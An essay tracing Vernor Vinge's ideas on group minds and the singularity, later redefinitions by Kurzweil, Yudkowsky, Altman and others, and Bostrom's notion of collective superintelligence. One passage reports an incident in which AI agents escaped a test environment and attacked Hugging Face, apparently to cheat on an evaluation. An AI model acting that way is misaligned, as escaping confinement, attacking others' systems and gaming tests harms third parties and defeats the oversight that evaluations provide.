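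Vinge (2010) pointed out in a talk that the human side of the network is limited to a few billion people, however effective the network becomes, while the machine side has much more room to grow. If 700 million people take part in a world of seven billion, recruiting everyone else multiplies the number of participants by ten, but there are then no more people to recruit. Better hardware can also give the machine side a tenfold increase, and further improvements can do so again.

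Better software might still get more out of the same people, so their number does not cap what the whole network can do. But if the machines keep improving and the people don't, the machines will do a growing share of the thinking. The Internet scenario would then gradually turn into the AI scenario, and it might be hard to say when the change happened.

### A taxonomy of group minds

In the summer of 2012 Vinge gave a talk on group minds at Singularity University, a school for futurists and entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley. According to his host's account, *Vernor Vinge on Group Minds*, he meant technologies that let ordinary people work together on problems at a speed and scale not seen before, rather than literal group minds like those of the Tines, the aliens in his novels who think as packs of doglike animals. He thought tools for combining human thinking might open a path to the singularity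 that was "more probably benign" than building an AI.

Vinge proposed treating group minds as new kinds of animals and classifying them. His headings included how long a group lasts, how quickly it can change its policies, how it motivates its members, how fast it recruits and whether it steals or kills. Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers write online, would fit five of the others roughly like this:

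| Heading | Vinge's range | Wikipedia in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Top down or bottom up | Two founders started it, but volunteers wrote nearly all of it |
| Goal | Narrow, as in crowdsourcing, or broad | Fairly narrow: to write an encyclopedia, though on every subject |
| Size | From two members to seven billion | Tens of thousands of regular editors and hundreds of millions of readers |
| Governance | Emergent, democratic, under a charismatic leader, a commercial service, a puppet of another group, or opaque | Mostly emergent, with rules that editors argue out among themselves |
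| Weaknesses | Attack by lawyers, police or armies, denial of service, hijacking, infiltration, misinformation | Chiefly misinformation, and infiltration by people with something to promote |

Vinge thought the commercial service was the most common form of governance at the time. The strangest was a kind of opaque group whose members do not know they belong to it. Wikipedia is a milder case, because it is unclear whether its readers are members. Counting them makes the group mind thousands of times larger than counting only the editors, and the taxonomy has no rule for deciding. It also has no category for how well a group thinks, so we need something else to judge which group minds, if any, could become superhuman.

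Vinge brought up Wikipedia when discussing a race between "Makers" and "Breakers". He argued that technology gives more power to people who want to wreck things, and that wrecking is always easier than making. Ten years earlier, he would have expected vandals to cripple a project like Wikipedia. Its success so far had impressed him, but he said abuse might still do it terrible damage.

Vinge's greatest hopes were for populisms, his name for very large groups with broad goals and tens of millions to billions of serious participants from a wide range of humanity. He thought a good-natured populism might be the only thing with both a wide enough view and enough attention to detail to give the Makers an advantage. But he also described a nationalistic version in a large country, which a government might encourage and then find taking control of its policies. He worried about abuse by the companies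 that run social networks from the top down, and about members who hand over their moral responsibility to the group. He thought a particular sort of group mind was benign, but the sort backed by a government might be worse than the populisms of the past.

### People as the first mover

Vinge had long compared the Singularity with the rise of human beings among the animals, when one species took over. By 2010 he thought it might be more like the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago. If most of the routes to the Singularity succeed, the result is many kinds of mind instead of one. A major question for him was whether the first to arrive would let the others develop or block them.

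At the Singularity Summit, Vinge said he used to dismiss crowdsourcing because biological brains do not improve as computers do. He changed his mind because so many brains were already available. AI researchers were still trying to build a machine that could pass the Turing test by conversing well enough for people to take it for human. But he said the world already had "seven billion machines that can pass the Turing Test", if those people were comfortable enough to take part and had the means to connect. Hundreds of millions were already doing so.

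For that reason, Vinge saw a good chance that people plus the Internet would be the first mover. He acknowledged that first movers in the biological past had done terrible things to their potential competitors, but he did not expect this one to wipe out the machines, because people can't resist tinkering with them. He thought that because it would be "profoundly human", it would have a very good chance of being in a position to guide whatever came next. In 1993 he had found no clear gain in safety from amplifying people, but a very large number of amplified people was now his main reason for optimism.

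An audience member asked how the crowd would reduce the risks in practice. Vinge said he was tempted not to answer, because one reason for wanting something as smart as the group mind was to find that out. He added that such a mind would let people examine more possibilities and more ways of dealing with them.

Guidance also requires acting on the dangers once they are found. A group mind that understands the threat is no better placed than the competing governments in Vinge's 1993 argument unless its members can agree to hold back, and Vinge doesn't explain in the talk how billions of people would do that. The head start may also be short, since the machines have much more room to improve. His earlier, more modest claim from 2010 is easier to believe. He said then that people were in a position to keep up with early events and "perhaps even influence them".

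### Selves that merge and split

The group minds of 2012 consist of separate people who keep their own names and opinions. Vinge doubted that minds would stay separate after the Singularity. In 1993 he wrote that a strongly superhuman intelligence, one that differs from ours in kind, would probably be "a Society of Mind" with "some very competent components". He took the term "Society of Mind" from a book by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who held that a mind consists of many small agents, none of them intelligent alone. In Vinge's version, some of the agents might be equal to humans. He imagined that some would only process signals, while others would be very human but so single-minded that we would put them in a mental hospital.

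Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidths (the amount of information a link carries per second), some far higher than speech or writing allows. They could then copy and merge pieces of an ego, and a self-awareness could grow or shrink to fit the problem. He called these essential features of strong superhumanity. He thought our idea of good and evil assumes "isolated, immutable minds" with only low-bandwidth links between them, and suggested that rules for telling self from others might one day depend on the bandwidth of the connection.

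Vinge thought that a direct link into the brain carrying 100 bits per second would be of great use to some stroke victims, and that a link into the optic nerve might carry about a million. A book of 200,000 words is roughly ten million bits of plain text, so sending it would take more than a day over the slow link and about ten seconds over the fast one. Two minds that exchanged memories at the faster rate would struggle to keep separate opinions.

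But limited bandwidth can't be the only thing that keeps minds separate. Two computers can stream video to each other and remain two computers, because neither uses the other's data to decide what to do. To merge, minds would presumably have to share memories and goals as well.

In *Nature, Bloody in Tooth and Claw?*, Vinge (1996) looked for present-day examples of such loose selves. Bacteria pass genes to one another across a huge range of types, so the losers' solutions survive in the kingdom as a whole. Corporations merge and split, and the knowledge of a failed one often lives on in others. Vinge also imagined a worldwide reasoning system with billions of nodes, many of superhuman power. Some would join into a very large organism to work on a complex problem, then break up into "smaller souls", perhaps of merely human size, for work that needs mobility. Competition in such a world would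 be more like sharing, because the losers would go on taking part.

Vinge found this vision frightening, since it undermines the notion of a persistent self, but not cruel. The corporate comparison may make it look gentler than it is. Employees of a failed firm survive and can look for other jobs, but it isn't clear that anyone survives the breakup of a self, even if its knowledge does.

In his 1998 reply to Hanson, Vinge described a more modest model, a creature with extraordinary intuition. He explained it in Minsky's terms. Its conscious part is an "apex agent" that makes decisions based on what it receives from an inner society of agents that is far more complicated than ours. The creature as a whole is more creative and competent than a person, although the apex agent itself need not think at a superhuman level.

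A large company already works somewhat like this. Sullivan made the comparison on the email list, saying that a human chief executive makes decisions on the basis of "superhuman levels of prior processing", though nobody's consciousness is superhuman. The model also shares a company's weakness: the apex agent can choose only among the options that reach it, and it may be unable to check how the lower levels arrived at them. Both the creature and the company have many parts, so if we call the creature one mind and the company a group, the reason must be that the creature's parts communicate much faster and have no careers of their own.

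### What it would mean for a network to wake up

Vinge never made clear whether a network that "wakes up" must become aware or only outperform people. Some of his wording suggests awareness. In 1993 he wrote about "awake" computers and the arrival of self-aware machines, and in 2005 he asked what would follow if the Internet attained "unquestioned life and intelligence". Glenn Zorpette, introducing the *IEEE Spectrum* report, considered the idea of a conscious machine central to every version of the singularity.

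But Vinge usually put "wake up" in quotation marks, and his definitions in that same report depend on performance, so the Internet and Digital Gaia count as superhuman beings when they are "sufficiently effective". He ended the essay by supposing that researchers might strip away one mystery of the mind after another and be left with "nothing but devices that are smarter than we are", and he wrote that this would be the singularity. The apex agent also suggests that superhuman minds don't need greater awareness, since it is no more aware than a person but belongs to a superhuman mind.

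The difference between the awareness and performance readings matters most for groups. In the same report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi argued that consciousness requires a single integrated system. A camera's sensor has a million light detectors, but they work independently, so together they are no more conscious than one of them. Zorpette and Horgan included no application of this theory to the Internet. If the theory is right, people who exchange messages are probably too loosely connected to form one consciousness, because the links between their brains are far looser than those within each brain. A group of such people could still design aircraft that no single member understands. Their network might therefore have woken up on the performance reading without anyone noticing, though it would not have done so on the awareness reading, however much it achieved.

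Brooks reported that he had once asked Peter Norvig of Google whether the company had noticed any unexpected emergent properties in its network, and Norvig said it had not. That is a natural question for someone looking for signs of awareness, but looking for superhuman performance would mean asking whether people and their machines together were doing intellectual work that no earlier institution could match. Vinge believed in 2012 that they were, yet he still spoke of the singularity as something to come. He did not say whether it still required awareness or simply more performance, or how much more would be enough.

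## How later writers changed the meaning of the singularity

Vinge never specified how far a mind or a network must surpass people for the Singularity to have arrived. Later writers set their own thresholds, mechanisms and dates, so two people who use the word today may mean different events. Three questions help to compare these versions: what exceeds human intelligence, what speeds up progress, and whether anyone can know the outcome in advance. In 1993 Vinge answered that machines, enhanced people, or networks together with their users would exceed human intelligence, that progress would speed up because these greater intelligences would do the inventing, and that our models of the future would fail.

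### Kurzweil's merger of people and machines

The inventor Ray Kurzweil helped popularise the word with his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In it he predicted that AI would reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and that people and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*).

Kurzweil bases his forecasts on his Law of Accelerating Returns. As Fisher and Severini explain, a single technology improves exponentially and then levels off, tracing an S-shaped curve. The next technology builds on it and improves faster. In computing, for example, vacuum tubes gave way to transistors, and single transistors to integrated circuits. Together, these curves produce exponential growth that does not level off. This would answer Vinge's fear that chips might stop improving, since another technology would replace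 them. But past successions can't guarantee that the next technology will arrive on time or at all.

Kurzweil draws one curve from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang, through life, brains and human technology, to the Singularity, and on to a time when intelligence saturates the universe. Unlike Vinge's account, his does not need a break at which something smarter than people takes over the inventing. He has called the Singularity our "destiny", and critics often accuse him of making a religious argument.

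A smooth exponential curve is an awkward place to put a singularity, because no point on it is special. Let P be the level of technology, P₀ its level at the start, t the time that has passed and k a constant. If technology grows in proportion to its present level, then

dP/dt = kP, so P = P₀ × e^(kt).

P is finite at every date, and the curve has the same shape wherever one stands on it. To get a singularity in the mathematical sense, growth has to be faster, for instance in proportion to the square of P:

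dP/dt = kP², so P = P₀ / (1 − kP₀t).

Here P becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(kP₀). An exponential curve has no such vertical limit, although Fisher and Severini write that "singularity" first referred to a point where exponential progress approaches something like one.

Kurzweil therefore needs a yardstick to pick out 2045, and the one he chose compares machines with the whole of humanity. His calculation in the 2005 book goes roughly as follows:

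1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second.
2. Ten billion brains, a round figure for humanity, therefore perform about 10²⁶.
3. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy a computer that also performs 10²⁶ calculations per second.
4. The world will then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computation, which is a billion times a thousand dollars.
5. Therefore the machine intelligence created in that one year will be about a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today.

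This standard is far stricter than Good's, which compared the machine with any one man. It also avoids implying that the singularity arrived as soon as a firm could outdo its cleverest employee. But it counts only calculations, so ten billion hermits would score as highly as ten billion people who trade, teach and argue, even though the hermits would have no science. It also ignores how well software uses the hardware. Under Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", each tenfold increase in hardware would add the same amount to the software's effectiveness, so a billionfold increase would add that amount only nine times.

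Kurzweil kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), where he defined the Singularity by the merger. He expects people to connect their brains to artificial neurons in the cloud, giving them millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. On this account, the intelligence that exceeds ours would be our own, enhanced by technology. The merger would let people "ride that curve", as Moravec had told Vinge he intended to.

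Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Kurzweil's singularity as an unmistakable break after which technological progress is impossible to predict. That description fits Vinge's singularity better. Kurzweil expects a profound change, but he projects it along a continuous curve and forecasts what comes after it.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky (2007) was complaining that people mashed different ideas together into "Singularity paste". In a short essay on three major schools of singularity thought, he gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim:

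- Accelerating change. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which allow fairly precise forecasts. He named Kurzweil as an advocate.
- Event horizon. The core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that minds better than ours will make a future different in kind. The strong claim is that nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do without being at least as smart, so the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. The advocate he named was Vinge.
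- Intelligence explosion. The core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction until it reaches physical limits. He named Good and himself.

The comparison with a chain reaction makes the last claim more exact. If each improvement in intelligence leads on average to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, the first one leads to nine more in total and the process dies out. If the average stays above one, the process keeps growing. AI could help to improve AI in either case, so showing that it does is not enough to establish a runaway.

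Yudkowsky argued that the three schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's Law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other schools. One holds that no one can predict what happens after that point, and the other holds that an intelligence explosion would make progress faster than the old trend.

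He associated Vinge with the event horizon thesis because he regarded it as the original meaning of "singularity". The thesis fits the 1983 column well, with its comparison to a black hole. It is also what Vinge added to Good, whose argument for an intelligence explosion did not depend on the future being unknowable.

The 1993 essay is harder to assign to one school. In it Vinge describes "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", perhaps in the blink of an eye, and mentions a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours. He begins the next paragraph by saying that it is fair to call "this event" a singularity, and then adds that our models must be discarded. The magazine version, *Technological Singularity*, has the same order. Vinge is therefore using "singularity" to name the runaway, and the failure of our models is its consequence. He also dates the event by extending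 a hardware trend, as the accelerating-change school does. Yudkowsky's label fits Vinge's emphasis, but the essay could be placed in any of the three schools.

Vinge mostly avoids the contradictions because he applies the ideas to different periods. He uses the trend to estimate when superhuman intelligence will arrive, the runaway to describe its arrival, and the horizon to describe what follows. But he contradicts himself when he says that developments once expected in a million years will probably happen within the next century, because that is a forecast about the period beyond the horizon.

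Yudkowsky illustrates the strong event-horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it did. But a poor player who could not guess any of its moves could still predict that Deep Blue would beat them. The example therefore better supports the claim that we can't predict a superior mind's methods than the claim that we can't predict the outcome.

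### Sandberg's wider sorting

In the 1990s the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg distinguished three versions of the singularity: a "transcension" in which people become something unknowable, an inflexion point where progress stops accelerating, and a horizon past which we can't predict. He considered the transcension the most dangerous version, because people tend to stop thinking once they declare the future unknowable.

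By 2013 his list had grown to nine overlapping meanings. Three of them, accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion, match Yudkowsky's schools. Two more define the singularity by a single feature: technology that speeds up the development of technology, and the emergence of superintelligence by any route. The other four are a phase transition to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the inflexion point, and progress that becomes infinite in a finite time.

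Some of these could happen without any superhuman mind. At an inflexion point, progress is at its fastest and about to slow down, which is nearly the opposite of runaway progress. Yudkowsky dismissed this meaning as a definition without an argument, since it leaves open why the moment would matter. The phase transition comes closest to Vinge's group minds, because the way the parts work together changes, while the parts themselves may stay much the same.

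### Altman and Musk

Technology executives have begun to use the word for the present. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman (2025), the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In physics, an event horizon hides whatever is inside it from outside observers, and nothing that crosses it can return. Vinge's comparison with a black hole depends on the future being hidden, but Altman seems to mean that there is no way back, since he freely describes what lies ahead. He expected AI systems to work out novel insights in 2026 and thought robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. He thought people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s, but admitted that nobody knows how far beyond human-level intelligence AI can go.

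Altman argued that AI-assisted research would speed up AI development. Scientists were telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times more productive, and researchers could use existing systems to build better ones. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", distinct from an AI system autonomously updating its own code. He also described an economic loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more computing infrastructure, and expected robots to eventually build more robots.

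In *Past the event horizon*, Kahn (2025) took Altman's horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, a stronger claim than Altman made about the systems of the day. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, used a more demanding threshold in *Import AI 458*. He thought recursive self-improvement would start with an AI system smart enough to develop its own successor, and in May 2026 he wrote that people might soon be able to build one.

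Altman wrote that progress always looks vertical when we look forward and flat when we look back, but that "it's one smooth curve". This describes an exponential fairly well, but it makes his opening claim hard to check, because a smooth exponential curve has no horizon to pass. He therefore needs a measure, as Kurzweil did, and he does not give one. The closest he comes is a remark that ChatGPT is in some sense already more powerful than any human who has ever lived. His reason is that hundreds of millions of people rely on it, which shows its reach more than its intelligence.

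In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that we are now "in the singularity". Elon Musk wrote the same on X in reply to a post about recent advances. The post mentioned an incident that month in which agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident did not prove the singularity had arrived, because the AI had not set its own goals or sustained itself, and OpenAI could still shut it down.

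Jackson's conditions concern control, which Good and Vinge treated separately from intelligence. A docile machine could still start Good's intelligence explosion, and a system of ordinary ability could escape its operators' control without driving any progress. The Hugging Face attack is serious evidence about the safety of AI agents but weak evidence for or against a singularity in Vinge's sense.

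The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined the word. He tried several definitions, including growth beyond human control, Kurzweil's merger, a future nobody can foresee, and Good's machine that surpasses the cleverest person at everything. He argued that the world of July 2026 met none of them. He also traced Musk's remarks of this kind back to 2017. In February 2025 Musk said we were "on the event horizon of the singularity", but without a definition, nobody can say what changed between that statement and the one in 2026.

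Musk repeated the claim in November 2026. On the 20th, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's AI model Claude. Two days later, Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the singularity. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he did not say which model he meant and offered no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that AI still could not drive a car in all conditions, which most 17-year-olds learn to do in 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) adds that researchers have not agreed on a threshold for superintelligence.

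LeCun's objection is strong against superintelligence in the usual sense, which requires superhuman performance in nearly all domains. It is weaker against the singularity, because a system that can't drive could still take over AI research, which is enough for a feedback loop. If the proof is correct, it would show that a mathematician and an AI can together do what generations of mathematicians could not. One proof can't show that such partnerships now drive progress in general, but they are closer to Vinge's intelligence amplification than to a lone superhuman machine.

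### Vinge as the prophet of one machine

Later definitions of the singularity largely leave out the role of people. El Cronista describes it as a scenario in which artificial intelligence far surpasses human capabilities and accelerates technology. Fisher and Severini, whose history is more detailed, find three mechanisms in Vinge's 1993 essay: constant acceleration, an intelligence explosion, and competition, which they describe as a race to create superintelligent machines. All three are in the essay, but a reader would not learn from them that three of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence involved people.

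In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) quotes Vinge's 1983 forecast of "intelligences greater than our own" and explains it as a superintelligent AI that exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. He gives recursive self-improvement as the proposed mechanism. But Vinge wrote of "intelligences" in the plural, and his 1983 column left open how they would arise. The idea of recursive self-improvement came from Good, and Vinge took it up only in 1993.

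The strength of Klainerman's criticism depends on the reading. He compares building a self-improving AI to trying to make life from simple chemicals. Chemists have produced many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another, and he thinks AI researchers are in a similar position with systems that improve parts of themselves under human direction. He adds that Vinge's system has no known counterpart in the physical world. This is a reasonable challenge to predictions of a machine that improves itself without people, but it is weaker against a network that includes people, because scientific communities already improve their own instruments, methods and training, however slowly. Klainerman also mentions a report that as many as 10,000 AI agents worked together on OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

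### Disagreements about the word and about the world

The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition | What exceeds human intelligence | What speeds up progress | Whether anyone can know the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | Machines design better machines | Not part of his definition |
| Vinge, 1993 | Machines, enhanced people, or networks with their users | Smarter minds take over the inventing | No, though in 1998 he claimed only that it would be harder to understand |
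| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | People merged with machines | Each technology helps to build the next | Largely, by extending trends |
| Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion, 2007 | Minds smarter than the smartest people | Each gain in intelligence helps to produce more | Not by extending earlier trends |
| Altman, 2025 | Digital superintelligence that people use | AI-assisted research and investment, later robots | In outline |
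| Musk, 2025–2026 | An unspecified superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated |
| Klainerman's reading of Vinge, 2026 | One AI that surpasses people at everything | The AI improves its own design | No |

A disagreement about the singularity is only about the word if both sides expect to observe the same things. If superintelligence arrived and the future stayed fairly predictable, people could argue about whether to call it a singularity without disagreeing about any fact. Much of the argument over whether we are already "in" the singularity is like this. Altman applies the word to a gradual process that includes today's AI-assisted research, while Marcus applies it to the later conditions that process might bring about, so both could be right about the state of AI in 2026.

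Later writers disagree about what comes next. Altman wrote in 2025 that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, whereas Marcus thinks it will probably not arrive this decade. Kurzweil expects computing to stay close to its long-run trend after machines surpass people, while Yudkowsky's strong claim implies that it will rise far above that trend. Altman's gentle transition would give governments years to adapt, but the hard takeoff that Vinge feared would be over in less than a hundred hours.

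Whether one mind or many will surpass us is an empirical question as well as a matter of definition. David Chalmers and Yudkowsky later developed the argument about machines that build better machines, while James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas expect an intelligence explosion to come from societies of people and AI systems. Someone who accepts Klainerman's version of Vinge will look for a single machine that redesigns itself, and could overlook a network that becomes superhuman even though its members stay ordinary.

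## What counts as a collective superintelligence

In chapter 3 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom presented collective superintelligence as one of three forms that a superintelligence could take. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, quote his definitions:

- A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster".
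- A collective superintelligence is a system "composed of a large number of smaller intellects" whose performance "across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

Speed superintelligence is much the same as Vinge's weak superhumanity, and quality superintelligence is close to his strong superhumanity. Vinge's nearest term for collective superintelligence is "group mind", but a group mind need not be superhuman.

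A collective superintelligence must be made up of intellects and excel in more than one domain. A network of chess players that could beat any opponent would not qualify, because it excels only at chess. Nor would a computer qualify merely because it has billions of transistors, since transistors are not intellects. The definition does not require good judgement. In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, Bostrom noted that a more collectively intelligent society is not necessarily better off or even wiser. By wisdom he meant the ability to "get the important things approximately right".

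### Loose and tight integration

Bostrom thought a collective superintelligence could be loosely or tightly integrated. His example of a loose one is MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's calibre arises once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Its inhabitants could become more tightly integrated by improving how they communicate and coordinate. Bostrom thought that with enough integration, such a society might become a single large mind and a quality superintelligence. He drew the same contrast when he asked whether the internet might become more than the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and house a unified "super-intellect".

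MegaEarth passes Bostrom's test through population size alone, which assumes that discoveries increase as fast as the number of researchers. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, one reader doubted this. The world may have a thousand times as many composers as in the eighteenth century, the reader wrote, but it does not have a thousand Mozarts. The reader blamed organisation, because the number of scientists can grow while the attention available to notice and spread their work does not. Another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If attention is the limit, most of MegaEarth's Einsteins might go unnoticed, and better organisation would help more than further growth.

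Bostrom also claimed that any of the three forms could, in time, develop the technology to create the other two. He therefore considered them equal in indirect reach, which includes the tasks a system can do by first building something else, but not in direct reach, the tasks it can do itself.

Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, found it odd to expect leaps in quality from vastly faster thinking, since he considered the two independent. He argued that AI had improved through better algorithms and greater capacity, not through faster processors alone.

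Wilks is right that speed alone does not produce quality, but Bostrom's claim is about what a superintelligence could invent. A human mind running a million times faster could spend a thousand years of its own time on brain science in under nine hours of ours, and might work out how to build a better mind. The claim assumes that the original intellects could do such research, and Vinge's sped-up dog could not. It also leaves open how long the research would take if it needed experiments that cannot be sped up.

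### Four thresholds

People who call a group superintelligent may have any of four comparisons in mind:

- The group beats its average member.
- The group beats its best member.
- The group beats any individual human, whether a member or not.
- The group vastly beats the best existing institutions.

Suppose four people take a quiz separately and score 10, 12, 14 and 16 out of 20, then take an equally hard quiz together. A joint score of 15 would beat their average of 13 but not the best member's 16. A score of 17 would beat the best member, but a champion elsewhere might score 19. A score of 20 would beat the champion too but still fall far short of Bostrom's standard, because a university could match it and also do other kinds of work, such as running a hospital. How often real groups outperform their best members is an empirical question.

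Large firms pass the third threshold at some kinds of work, as the Boeing 747 example showed. The simplest reason is what AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* calls aggregation, as when a large accounting firm gets through more accounts than one accountant can. The scientific community aggregates knowledge in the same way, since no individual could carry out all its experiments or master all its results. Neither firms nor the scientific community can beat individuals at everything. AISafety.info's *are corporations superintelligent* notes that a firm will not play great chess at one second per move, however many people it employs.

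To meet Bostrom's threshold, a collective would have to vastly outperform every current cognitive system. No present-day firm can do so, and neither can the scientific community or humanity as a whole, because each is itself a current cognitive system and cannot outperform itself. A future institution could qualify, because Bostrom fixed the comparison at the level of the early twenty-first century. He allowed that present-day humanity might be approaching superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, when people lived as hunter-gatherers.

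Most disputes over whether humanity is already a superintelligence come from this difference in thresholds. *Modeling Context, Collaboration, and Civilization in End-User Informatics* (2007) defines "managerial superintelligence" as any institutional ability to model and manage that substantially exceeds an individual's. By that definition, superintelligence has existed for at least a century and does not require superintelligent managers. AISafety.info, which follows Bostrom, counts corporations as superintelligent only in a limited sense, though it does not disagree with the paper about what corporations can do.

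*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that the individual was never the right unit of comparison, and that the meaning of "human scale" is unclear, because human intelligence is already collective. It gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, and concludes that the system was more intelligent than he was. The example shows only that the system outperformed one of its members. But the paper's wider point makes "any individual human" ambiguous, since a physicist with a library and a physicist raised without books would set very different standards.

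Bostrom's wording has contributed to the confusion. Wilks quotes his preliminary definition of superintelligence, which compares it with "the best current human minds". A firm might meet that definition without qualifying as a collective superintelligence. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), Bostrom also compares superintelligence with the combined intellectual capability of all humanity elsewhere in the book.

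*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), avoids the problem by setting one standard for individuals and groups. An artificial superintelligence must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, in virtually every domain of human activity and perhaps ten times faster. The experts have only the technology and culture of 2010. Without a fixed date, the standard would rise whenever people acquired better tools, and in the extreme case the experts could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer.

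A judge can use this standard to assess whether a system is superintelligent without first deciding whether it is one mind or many. But nobody can stage the contest, so the judge would have to estimate what the experts would have achieved.

### Which tasks suit a group

A group works best on a task it can divide into parts and do in parallel. A hundred people can proofread a hundred chapters in the time one person takes to proofread one, but they can't write a novel that way if each chapter depends on the one before. According to Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, the part of a job that can't be divided limits how much time extra workers can save.

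Let one worker take one unit of time to do a job. Suppose that n workers can share a fraction p of it equally, while the remaining 1 − p has to proceed step by step. The job then takes (1 − p) + p/n, so the speed-up S is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

If p = 0.9, a hundred workers give

S = 1 / (0.1 + 0.009) ≈ 9.2.

If a tenth of a job has to be done sequentially, a thousand workers can finish the job about 9.9 times as fast as one worker. No number of workers can make it more than 10 times as fast, because the sequential tenth still takes as long as before.

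*Superintelligence 5* identifies two ways to improve a collective: adding more intellects and organising them better. In this example, organisation matters far more. Hiring another 900 people raises the speed-up from 9.2 to 9.9. Rearranging the work so that only a hundredth of it is sequential raises the speed-up to about 50 with the original hundred people.

A faster mind does not have this problem if the whole job is thinking. If it thinks a hundred times faster, it finishes the sequential part a hundred times sooner. *Superintelligence 5* therefore suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence can do anything a collective can do, at least as well. But much research also involves waiting. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about what powerful AI could achieve, Dario Amodei observes that cells and animals run at a fixed speed and that many experiments have to follow one another.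 If a tenth of a project is spent waiting for cells to grow, a mind of any speed can make the project at most ten times faster, which is the same limit that a crowd of any size faces.

The value of p also depends on what counts as the job. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks that many of the major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. Work on any one of them may be largely sequential. But if a hundred remain to be made, a hundred teams can pursue them at once, so biology as a whole gains far more from extra researchers than any one project does.

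Amdahl's law leaves out the cost of coordination. Suppose that each worker adds one ten-thousandth of the original time in meetings, messages and corrections. The job then takes

0.1 + 0.9/n + 0.0001n.

The speed-up now peaks at about 8.4 with roughly 95 workers and falls to about 5 with a thousand.

The law also treats workers as interchangeable. If a problem needs both a chemist's and a historian's knowledge, neither may ever solve it alone, in which case there is no single-worker time to compare with the group's. Differences between people also help with guesswork. If each of a hundred researchers has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of finding a solution within a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent, compared with one per cent if they all think exactly alike. *Superintelligence 5* counters that a single fast mind could try different approaches at different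 times. This is possible only if the mind can think of those approaches and is willing to pursue ones it considers wrong.

New ideas can change both p and the length of the job. Amodei expects intelligence might find ways around some of the slow steps, for example by replacing an experiment on live animals with one in a dish. A collective could find such an idea, but adding more workers may not be enough to produce others. AISafety.info doubts that ten thousand average physicists would have invented general relativity. The formula can't settle that question, because it assumes one worker would eventually finish the job.

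### How to count minds

Bostrom's definition requires many smaller intellects, so applying it means deciding where one intellect ends and the next begins. Four features seem relevant: whether the parts share goals, whether they share memories, how much information passes between them, and whether they can disagree. Often some of these features suggest a single intellect while others suggest several.

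Shared goals are not enough to make one mind. The soldiers in an army may all want to win, but each still has their own mind. Shared goals are not necessary either, since someone torn between two careers is one person with conflicting goals.

AI systems can have the same memory but different goals. Suppose two companies use copies of the same model to negotiate a contract with each other. Both copies learned everything they know from the same training, which suggests they are one mind in two places. But for the purposes of the negotiation they are clearly two minds, because they have opposing goals and each withholds information from the other.

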